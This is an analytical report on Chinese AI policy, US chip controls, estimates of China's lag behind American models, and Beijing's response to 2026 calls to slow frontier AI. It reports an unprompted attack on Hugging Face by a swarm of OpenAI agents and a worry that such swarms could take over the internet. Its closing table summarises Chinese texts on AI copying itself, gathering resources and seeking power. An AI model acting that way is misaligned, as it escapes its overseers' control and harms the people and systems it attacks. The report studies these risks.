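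On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). When the ministry objected to an earlier American attempt to close chip loopholes in June, the remarks quoted in Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) included no threat of retaliation. Two days after the new threat, Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen. The ministry's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports was about to expire, and on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension until 27 January 2027.

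Beijing had imposed the same ban within a day of new US chip controls in December 2024. This time it had more to lose, because retaliation could have ended a truce that had lowered American tariffs. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, offers another explanation in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. She thinks Chinese officials blamed the new rule on divisions within the Trump administration and hoped the president would restrain its hawks. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the extended suspension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility", according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

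The mild response could also mean that Beijing did not see the loss of rented chips as an emergency. But two weeks is too soon to judge, and Chinese officials may have been waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. The two-month extension leaves them room to retaliate. The suspension of the mineral ban ends about three weeks before data centres must have their licences, so Beijing could bring the ban back before the American rule takes full effect.

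## From ChatGPT to AI Plus: what Beijing did as US models advanced

While Washington was restricting chips, American companies were pulling ahead of Chinese ones with better models. Beijing's first big decision about the new models concerned what chatbots could tell people. Funding and national targets came later and were mostly for putting AI to use.

### The chatbot rules of 2023

China already regulated algorithms when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Rules from March 2022 required platforms that recommend news and videos to "actively transmit positive energy", a requirement too vague to enforce. Rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment, this work gave the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) a registry of algorithms and some experience dealing with AI companies. The strict draft of April 2023 applied the same approach to chatbots.

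Later that month the Politburo called for the development of *tongyong* AI, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. China's top leaders had not used the term before, according to ChinaTalk. The Politburo wanted an "innovation ecosystem" for the technology behind chatbots. This goal was in tension with that of the regulator, the CAC, which wanted to control what chatbots produced.

Companies had a lot to lose from the draft, and Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its Ernie Bot a month earlier, quietly lobbied for changes. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested amendments. Under the final rules, which took effect on 15 August 2023, developers no longer had to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, but they had to take effective measures to improve it. The rules also exempted models that companies and research institutes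 did not offer to the public, so a laboratory could train a model of any size without a licence.

A standards committee linked to the CAC then specified the tests. To pass, a chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should not answer and no more than 5 per cent of those it should. Approval still took months for some companies. But the government put off a general AI law, and Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar, titled an analysis of the new approach "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

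The Carnegie Endowment suggests another reason officials relaxed a little. A chatbot's forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions. If this is right, part of the loosening had nothing to do with American progress.

### Does Beijing tighten when it feels strong?

Carnegie's account of policy cycles divides the years since 2017 into four periods. It explains policy by how confident Chinese leaders are in their country's technology and how well the economy is doing.

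| Period | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Low: China was catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | High, especially in facial recognition | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer chatbot rules, AI law delayed |
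| Since early 2025 | Restored by DeepSeek | Weak | Mixed |

Carnegie says that confidence in the technology and the strength of the economy moved together until 2025, when DeepSeek's success raised confidence while the economy remained weak. Its own figures only partly fit this account. Growth was healthy from 2017 to 2019, yet policy was loose. The crackdown began in 2020, a year of very slow growth, when officials stopped the payments company Ant Group from listing on the stock market. In both periods, confidence in the technology predicts policy better than the economy does.

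But confidence is hard to measure. An analyst who sees strict rules may infer that leaders felt confident, and then use that confidence to explain the rules. Four periods are also too few to rule out other causes. The crackdown coincided with Xi's campaign against inequality and the Party's hundredth anniversary, and the loosening in late 2022 coincided with public protests against Covid lockdowns.

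The years since DeepSeek's breakthrough are the best test so far of how confidence affects Beijing's AI policy. In March 2025 regulators issued rules requiring companies to label AI-generated content, starting that September. Officials also tightened control over AI researchers and over who could invest in leading companies. But they did not introduce licensing for the training of powerful models, and they pushed local governments and state companies to use AI as widely as possible. Confidence seems to have led Beijing to tighten control over people and content while keeping its policy on AI development permissive.

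### What changed after DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as the best American ones. Within weeks DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met Li Qiang, the premier, and Xi. The meeting with Xi, on 17 February, was for the heads of private companies in general. It included Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, whose businesses had been a main target of the crackdown.

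In ChinaTalk's debate between a believer and a sceptic, the believer takes the meeting with Xi as serious recognition of DeepSeek. The sceptic replies that the most prestigious seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD, and that a handshake from Xi does not guarantee unlimited support. Liang's meeting with the premier was about the government's annual work report. The report that followed repeated the existing AI Plus initiative and mentioned wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers. Nothing in it suggested that Liang had asked for help to build AGI.

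In January 2025 the Bank of China also announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. The package was not only for models, and included loans, shares, bonds and insurance for companies working on chips, data, robots, new materials and biomanufacturing. Stargate, an American data-centre project, was intended to spend about $100 billion a year on computing alone. The Bank of China's chairman named computing centres as a priority, so a good part of the money might still go to them, but sceptics doubt that state banks, which avoid risk, would put much of it into AGI.

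State companies and local governments rushed to install DeepSeek's models, even though many were deep in debt. Doctors used the models to help plan treatments, and officials used them to search for missing people. Private investors were more cautious, and venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier.

On 25 April the Politburo held its study session on AI. According to the Jamestown Foundation, it was Xi's first major intervention on the subject since a similar session in October 2018. He told his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". He wanted advances in basic theory, methods and tools, as well as Chinese hardware and software that did not depend on foreign suppliers. He also warned that AI could bring unprecedented risks.

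A study session's effect depends on what ministries do next, because the session itself does not allocate money. In June, the industry ministry met to act on Xi's instructions. It told officials to plan for both general-purpose and industry-specific models, and to use them throughout manufacturing. It also wanted strong AI companies, open-source communities and tools to detect deepfakes.

### AI Plus

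In August 2025 the State Council turned the AI Plus slogan into a detailed policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). The policy came almost three years after ChatGPT's release, about the same gap as between Reagan's Star Wars speech and the scientists' letter to Deng. It is addressed to every province and ministry and covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation.

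The State Council wants AI broadly integrated into all six fields by 2027, with more than 70 per cent of users having adopted new smart devices and AI agents. It wants adoption above 90 per cent by 2030, when the "intelligent economy" is to be a major source of growth, and a "smart society" by 2035. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the 2030 target as integrating AI into 90 per cent of the economy, but the target covers only the adoption of these devices and agents. The devices include phones, cars, computers and watches, so officials could meet much of the target by counting new phones with AI features.

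The measures range from AI for plant breeding to companionship apps and virtual teachers. Officials are to set up trial centres where companies can test applications, and to be more tolerant of failed experiments. The government also promises more funding, "patient capital" and better risk management for state investments, but it gives no total. Much of the spending will therefore depend on local governments, state companies and banks.

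The section on models is more ambitious. The State Council wants research into new model designs, more efficient training and several technical approaches at once. It also wants better Chinese AI chips and faster progress on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. But the national computing network is meant to supply computing power that is cheap, easy to use and "accessible to all", which is almost the opposite of reserving the best chips for one laboratory.

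The State Council also wants universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects. Beijing would be unlikely to encourage people to publish its best models if it regarded them as the equivalent of nuclear weapons. In 2025 it evidently thought the benefits of sharing outweighed the risks, but this could change if a Chinese model became dangerous enough.

On jobs, the State Council recommends training, using AI to assess risks to employment, and supporting innovations that create work. This would be a modest response if its officials expected machines to do most intellectual work within a few years. They may expect this and prefer not to alarm people, but the timetable, whose last milestone is in 2035, also suggests gradual change.

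A later order applied the policy to factories. CSET's translation, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes plans to select 1,000 companies as examples for others to follow and to put three to five general-purpose large models to deep use in manufacturing. Beijing therefore wants several strong suppliers rather than a single national champion. In Opinions issued in October 2026, the Party and the State Council promised to extend AI Plus further and to build systems for monitoring AI risks, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*.

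### The Five-Year Plan

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. The Star reports that the draft mentioned AI 52 times, up from 11 in the 2021 plan. The tone had also changed. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun says that five years earlier, Chinese science policymakers still saw themselves as catching up and did not want to fall too far behind the United States.

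The main passages on AI in EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, cover computing, models, applications and rules. The government will support national clusters of data centres, buy or lease computing services, and reduce computing costs for small companies. It will also monitor and schedule computing power across the country. For "ultra-large-scale" clusters it promises only feasibility studies, as it does for projects such as a lunar research station and a western route for moving water from southern China to the north. Beijing may well build these projects, but it has not yet committed to them.

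The plan says the government will encourage work on AI agents, robots and swarms while "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" for the same passage of the draft. Xinhua is a state news agency, so officials apparently did not mind foreigners reading it that way. The plan then says that valuable applications should drive the use and improvement of models.

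The plan also promises "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs. MIT FutureTech translates this as "extraordinary measures" and connects it with China's bid to lead in AI and quantum technology. In EUCLERA's text, however, the listed priorities are integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI models appear in a separate section on frontier science, alongside nuclear fusion, brain research and deep-sea exploration. The strongest language is about things foreigners might refuse to sell to China, which fits Beijing's response to the chip controls.

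The chapters on AI contain no budget for frontier training. Their regulatory section covers algorithm registration, security assessments, early warning and emergency response, but sets no limit on how capable a model can be. On paper, at least, Beijing had decided neither to race all-out nor to hold back.

### Is AGI at the centre of Chinese strategy?

In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation argued that AGI had become central to Beijing's AI strategy, but Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers' goal was "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI throughout the economy. Both rely on official policy. The table shows the strongest evidence for each reading in each document, though neither source discusses every document listed.

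| Document | Evidence that AGI is central | Evidence that use comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | Leaders called for *tongyong* AI by name | The *People's Daily* soon explained it as AI that can do several kinds of task |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Xi wanted breakthroughs in basic theory | State television stressed applications |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | Officials were to plan for general-purpose models | The models were for upgrading factories |
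| AI Plus, August 2025 | New model designs and very large clusters | Targets count devices and agents in use |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | "Pathways towards general AI" | Applications drive improvements in models |

Jamestown describes frontier research and widespread use as two parts of Beijing's AI policy that support each other: use brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs make China self-reliant and could lead to AGI. It traces the focus on frontier research to the 2017 national AI plan, which included research on "general" AI models and theory. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI's frontiers. Jamestown argues that this presupposed an ambition to build AGI, even though he did not use the term.

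This argument is hard to refute, because almost any support for basic research or large models could count as support for AGI. Jamestown, for example, links the AI Plus targets to AGI because they include intelligent agents, but an agent that books train tickets is far from a machine that can do most intellectual work. Likewise, the industry ministry's "general-purpose large models" are just models that aren't built for one industry.

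Jamestown's evidence from below the national level is stronger, and shows that some state institutions are pursuing AGI by name. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries, tries to build agents with the core abilities of a human mind. In 2024 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a centre for AGI software. Shanghai's April 2025 programme divided AGI into fields including robots, scientific research and brain-inspired systems.

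They may be pursuing AGI differently from OpenAI, which trains ever larger models on ever more chips. The Five-Year Plan includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" under brain science. People who look for a Chinese AGI programme only in giant data centres could miss such work. But the sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate is right that many AI research programmes would have produced AGI had they succeeded, and a government usually funds several unproven approaches when it is unsure which to back.

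Local programmes can also be less impressive than their names suggest. Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" competition for more than 120 companies, and Anhui offered subsidies to winning projects that moved to the province. These competitions look more like ordinary efforts to attract investment. Qian warns that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

Chan's evidence is that the national programmes and the industry emphasise cheaper models, wide adoption, and robots and other physical products. Robots and other "embodied AI" are a key target of a new national venture capital fund worth about $138 billion. The effort he compares to the Manhattan Project is China's push to make its own chips.

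However, Chan attributes this emphasis to shortages of chips and capital as well as to government policy. A country without enough of either for a huge training run will look for cheaper models whatever its preference. His testimony therefore shows how Beijing uses limited means, but not what it would choose if Chinese companies had as many chips as American ones. ChinaTalk's sceptic thinks China could do more with the chips it has. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them across smaller centres that were often underused.

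Chan's statement that AGI is not the goal also seems too strong. A month before he testified, China's legislature had adopted a plan that includes exploring ways to reach it. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* makes the more careful claim that Beijing is putting broad use ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, an article for the German think tank MERICS, adds that Beijing considers AI unlike any other general-purpose technology. Beijing could hold that view and still care most about using AI.

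The record fits Chan's account of Beijing's priorities better than Jamestown's. The measurable targets concern the use of AI, and the plan's urgent language is about chips. AGI is now an official aim, as Jamestown says, but calling it "central" implies that Beijing would give up other things for it, and none of these documents shows that.

Even a firm belief in AGI might not start a race, because Aschenbrenner's prediction depends on Chinese leaders coming to fear a decisive American lead in superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, gave the impression that Chinese AI companies believed in AGI but not in superintelligence. This is one observer's view of companies, not of the Politburo. Still, leaders who expected AI to become as capable as a good engineer and then improve slowly would have much less reason to fear coming second.

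### Signs of a state-run frontier project

China could be running an AGI project that it has left out of its published plans. If so, outsiders might notice the government pooling chips, hiding people and sites, or giving military work to the leading laboratories.

The clearest of these signs is China's tighter control over foreign travel by AI staff. China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. In 2026 it extended the restrictions to leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September, some founders and executives in AI and chips also needed official approval for their spouses and children to go abroad, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. The report relies on unnamed sources, who said the government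 planned to extend the restrictions to more people over time.

Separate rules covering far more than AI took effect on 15 September. They allow the authorities to stop people from leaving China if they are thought to endanger the country's industrial or technological security (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

Such controls would be expected around a secret programme, but a simpler explanation is that the government wants to keep valuable engineers and technology in China. It would have reason to do so even if the engineers were building only consumer products. In 2025, officials in Zhejiang told recruiters to stop approaching DeepSeek's staff. Chinese officials became more worried about losing people and technology after Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought the AI company Manus for $2 billion. The government ordered Meta to undo the purchase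 and moved to limit American investment in sensitive companies.

Chinese laboratories have also continued to publish a great deal. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that they release detailed technical reports and models that anyone can download. The nuclear scientists of the 1960s did not publish their designs. When Chan testified, Beijing was guarding people more closely than results, though secrecy about unpublished work may have grown since.

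The military evidence is harder to interpret. According to Janes, the Five-Year Plan prioritises what the armed forces call "intelligentised" warfare, which includes AI and autonomous weapons. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and appeared more than 150 times in military and defence-industry procurement records. Reuters could not verify this. The armed forces can also download DeepSeek's open-weight models without the company's help, so a tender that names DeepSeek does not prove that the company has a military contract. Even a contract would show only that the armed forces use AI. Evidence of a state frontier project would be an order to train a more powerful model, along with the money and chips to do so.

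Pooling chips would be the most informative sign, because a frontier model needs large numbers of them working together. ChinaTalk found no centralised AGI project in early 2025, and Transformer's report of May 2026 found no concerted move to centralise computing. Neither covers a project that began after May 2026, which might not be visible yet.

The national computing network could make pooling chips easier, since Beijing will know where they are and who is using them. But the network would not be enough by itself, because training a very large model requires chips linked by extremely fast connections, usually at one site or a few close together. A network that sends jobs to scattered data centres is better suited to running finished models. Beijing would probably have to build a few huge clusters or take over existing ones, and the feasibility studies in the Five-Year Plan could lead to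 that.

The American rule of November 2026 makes concentrating chips more attractive to Beijing. When chips were easier to rent abroad, several Chinese companies could train large models at the same time. With fewer chips available, officials might reserve them for one or two laboratories. Or they might give chips to factories and hospitals, which would fit AI Plus, and leave the companies to compete for the rest.

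## Could China overtake if the United States slowed down?

The Chinese government's willingness to keep advancing AI during an American slowdown matters only if Chinese laboratories are able to. Dario Amodei of Anthropic assumes they are. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he calls on AI companies to slow down without letting China overtake them.

Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The second is that, during the same summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators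 check that they have, but he does not want them to stop training models.

His argument about China has five steps:

1. An extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if companies used the time for safety research.
2. A Chinese lead would be very dangerous. Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies were avoiding, and if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily.
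3. Chinese projects will not slow down unless governments reach a global agreement, which would be hard to verify.
4. Until then, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.
5. They should therefore make their lead as large as possible.

To widen the US lead, Amodei asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the renting of chips abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants better protection against model theft and measures against distillation. These measures would also help Anthropic compete with cheaper Chinese rivals, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

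The argument depends on how large the lead is and on whether Chinese laboratories would keep up their speed with nobody ahead of them.

### Measuring the lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months.

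Epoch compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, led that spring by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Alibaba's closed model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, scored slightly lower, so including closed Chinese models would probably not have changed the result much.

The four-month figure measures how long ago a closed model first matched today's best open model, not how long the open model would take to reach today's frontier. Epoch put the distance to the frontier at eight points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching an American model released 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 came out, the best American model had reached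 60. If American progress stopped, Chinese laboratories would still have to close that gap, so the relevant lead may be closer to eight months than to four.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

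AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because there are only a few and the networks have no active defenders. It also says that its results cannot be extended to other abilities and do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two American models made in April 2026. Later tests suggest that matching those jumps will take some time. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind in cyber abilities. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but was still far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws.

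These estimates mostly compare released models, so they are weak evidence about what laboratories use internally. Measuring the lag in months can also exaggerate the practical difference. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

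Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. An advantage in hacking that the other side can't defend against would matter a great deal, but a slightly higher score on a general index would not by itself give a country more drones.

### Money and chips

Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, according to Chan. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. The four largest American data-centre companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of over $160 billion each, which is about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. This comparison leaves out other Chinese companies and the Chinese state. Chinese companies may also get more for their money on labour and construction, which are cheaper in China, but not on imported chips.

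Estimates of the gap in computing power range from the AI Futures Project's fivefold in 2025 to 80,000 Hours' sixteenfold. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, because American chips are divided among more companies and uses. Extra chips bring diminishing returns in research, so he thinks this may make the American laboratory about 1.9 times as fast. (This is close to assuming that speed rises with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87.)

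If Parrack is right, the American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with less than a third of its own compute. It could use the rest for safety work or for serving customers and still keep its lead. Slowing from 1.9 times the Chinese speed to the same speed would stop the lead from growing but would not reduce it, so Amodei's limit applies only to any slowing beyond that point.

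China could respond by pooling its chips. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argued in 2025 that progress depends on how much compute a country puts into a single project. It estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, all of China's compute would equal about 11 per cent of the US total. A single Chinese project using all of it could therefore rival a leading American laboratory, but it would have to take chips from every factory, hospital and company that AI Plus is meant to supply.

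### Would Chinese laboratories slow down too?

*America First*, an essay from August 2026, points out that some Americans who warn that China would overtake a slower United States also say that Chinese laboratories advance by copying American models. These claims are in tension because, if Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, a US slowdown would slow China too, even without a treaty.

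Chinese laboratories have copied a good deal. In February 2026, Anthropic complained of distillation that involved more than 16 million exchanges with its models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *2028* (SolaScript, 2026). Chinese researchers also learn from published American work and from seeing which products succeed. Knowing that something is possible saves them from using scarce chips on ideas that fail.

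The size of the gap offers a rough check on how much this helps. If American laboratories were 1.9 times as fast and Chinese ones got no help from them, Chinese laboratories would make about 6.3 months' worth of American progress in a year, so their lag would grow by nearly six months every year. Instead it has stayed at several months. Chinese laboratories may be getting a lot of help from American work, or the American compute advantage may be worth less than Parrack thinks. Chan says they have stayed close for several reasons, including more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing abroad and distillation.

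*America First* calls the idea speculation, and cites mainly social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate. It proposes measuring how much of each Chinese release comes from the public capabilities of American models, which would be useful to know. It also suggests that US companies could slow public releases while continuing to advance internally. This might preserve the American lead, but it would not address Amodei's concern about AI speeding up research inside the laboratories.

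Chinese progress probably would not stop if the United States slowed down. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories publish innovations that American researchers respect. DeepSeek designed a way for models to process long texts with less computation, and Zhipu adopted it. Chinese laboratories could therefore still learn from one another. OpenAI likewise kept advancing after it caught up with Google. Lawfare notes that it overtook Google using a design that Google had published.

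Kimi K3 is evidence for both sides. *America First* says it definitely borrowed from American models, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain its weakness at hacking. A model trained on another's answers will probably learn little about subjects that the other refuses to discuss. An American slowdown might cut off new material for Chinese laboratories to copy. But Moonshot has released K3's weights, so other Chinese companies could still build on it.

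Domestic chips matter more in a long slowdown than in a short one. Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures Chan cites, whereas Nvidia had 90 per cent or more before 2023. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, a smaller competitor, planned to deliver 500,000. Chinese factories aimed to increase advanced production fivefold within one to two years. These are plans, and the factories have trouble making advanced chips without flaws, but Chinese laboratories would probably still have more domestic chips at the end of a two-year pause than at the start.

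American policy could also make Chinese laboratories less dependent on American models. If Washington manages to stop distillation, they will be slower at first but will have to learn to work without it. A later American pause would then slow them less. Amodei's measures to widen the American lead could therefore weaken one reason to think that the United States could safely use that lead to slow down.

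### A twelve-month pause

Suppose the United States leads by six months, meaning that Chinese laboratories at their current speed would need six months to match today's best American models. Suppose American progress then stops for a year. The result depends on when the Chinese laboratories begin to slow down, and on how much of their speed they keep without anyone to follow.

| Speed China keeps | China slows only after catching up | China slows as soon as the pause begins |
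|---|---|---|
| 100% | China 6 months ahead | China 6 months ahead |
| 50% | China 3 months ahead | Level |
| 25% | China 1.5 months ahead | US 3 months ahead |

In the middle column, China catches up after six months and advances at the reduced speed for the other six. It finishes three months ahead at 50 per cent speed and one and a half months ahead at 25 per cent. Amodei's limit holds exactly here, because dependence reduces the size of China's lead, but any pause longer than six months still puts China ahead unless its progress stops altogether.

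In the right-hand column, China moves slowly for the whole year. The longest the United States could pause without falling behind is its lead divided by the fraction of normal speed at which China continues. With a six-month lead, that is 12 months if China continues at 50 per cent of its normal speed and 24 months at 25 per cent.

The middle column is probably closer to what would happen. Existing American models would still be ahead of Chinese ones for the first six months, and Chinese laboratories could keep distilling them unless the American companies cut off access. But planning a new model takes months, so Chinese laboratories would begin to feel the lack of American guidance before they had fully caught up.

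The size of the US lead matters as much as China's speed. If the lead is four months instead of six and China keeps its full speed, China ends the year eight months ahead. If the lead is eight and a half months, China ends the year three and a half months ahead.

Amodei is proposing a slower pace, not a complete stop, so American laboratories would lose much less of their lead. Suppose the two countries were advancing equally fast, and American laboratories then worked at half speed for a year. They would make six months of progress while Chinese laboratories made 12. A six-month lead would fall to zero, but China would not get ahead. If American laboratories had been advancing faster than Chinese ones before the slowdown, they would keep some of their lead.

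The example measures progress in months of work at the speed Chinese laboratories had before the pause. It assumes that this speed is steady and that a single index can capture progress, but China could catch up in general ability while still months behind in hacking. The example also assumes that nobody steals a model, that China gets no sudden increase in chips, and that American companies don't continue in secret.

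It also leaves out recursive self-improvement, the main reason Amodei wants to slow down. If the leading country can use its AI to speed up further AI research, a Chinese lead of one and a half months could grow quickly. Without that effect, the United States might regain the lead soon after restarting, because it would still have far more compute. American laboratories could also learn from Chinese models, especially if Chinese companies continued to publish them.

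### How large a lead is enough?

Qian, a researcher at GovAI who published her argument in ChinaTalk in December 2026, doubts that any lead would feel large enough to Americans. She infers from US policy that the implicit goal is to be as far ahead as possible. Americans see Chinese models trailing on general tests but still worry that China has some other advantage. She examines six of these possible advantages, including talent, electricity and data.

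She finds little evidence that China is winning back its researchers. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. These figures are good evidence against a mass return, but they don't count graduates who never left China, and DeepSeek has shown that a small team can do a lot.

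China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Qian adds that China generates less per person than the United States, but this seems irrelevant because a data centre needs a large supply in one place. Her stronger argument is that electricity can't replace chips. Cheap power makes it easier to run inefficient chips, but China would still have too few good ones.

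She argues that Chinese and American laboratories also start with similar data, because both train on a mostly Western internet. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, and China's big platforms do not share their data. More progress now comes from post-training, in which companies refine a model with specialised data and practice tasks. By one estimate, post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would rise from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent by late 2026. China's industry for supplying this kind of data is at a much earlier stage. The Party's surveillance records would be of limited help in teaching a model to write software.

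Qian concludes that the demand to "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. This is a real danger when nobody says how large a lead would be enough, but the required lead can in principle be estimated. For example, if Chinese laboratories kept working at full speed, the United States would need a lead of at least six months, plus some margin for measurement error, to pause completely for six months without being overtaken. Someone who wants a larger lead should be able to explain which of these estimates is wrong.

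The best reply to Qian is that a lead can disappear suddenly. Parrack warned in October that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing models or research secrets. He cites a 2024 RAND report to argue that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a determined government. Americans may therefore be reasonable to feel insecure with a six-month lead, even if they are wrong about Chinese electricity or data.

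The risk of theft is a poor reason to wait for a larger lead before slowing down, because a spy who stole the newest American model would erase a 12-month lead as easily as a six-month one. Better security would make even a six-month lead more dependable, and Parrack argues that slowing down would give laboratories time to improve their security.

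## How Beijing answered the American calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace of frontier AI development, and Elon Musk backed them. The Chinese replies over the next three months are the most direct evidence yet of how Beijing sees an American slowdown. They do not show how Beijing would respond to an offer from the US government to slow down, because Washington rejected the idea. In September Donald Trump called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a myth and said the United States had to keep its advantage over China, according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*.

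### What Chinese officials had already said about control

Chinese official texts mentioned the danger of losing control of AI long before Amodei's essay, so Beijing did not invent the concern to answer him. The table lists the main texts, drawing on Sheehan's *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) and CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

| Date | Text | On control | Standing |
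|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms from the science ministry's expert committee | AI should be "always under human control" | Soft law from one ministry |
| October 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | Repeats the principle | Diplomatic position |
| July 2024 | Decision of the Party's Third Plenum | China should set up oversight of AI safety | Party policy direction |
| September 2024 | AI safety framework, under the internet regulator (CAC) | Future AI might copy itself, gather resources and seek power | Guidance |
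| September 2025 | Expanded version of the framework | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first | Guidance |
| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents from the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry | "Operational loss of control" is a security risk | Requirements for developers |

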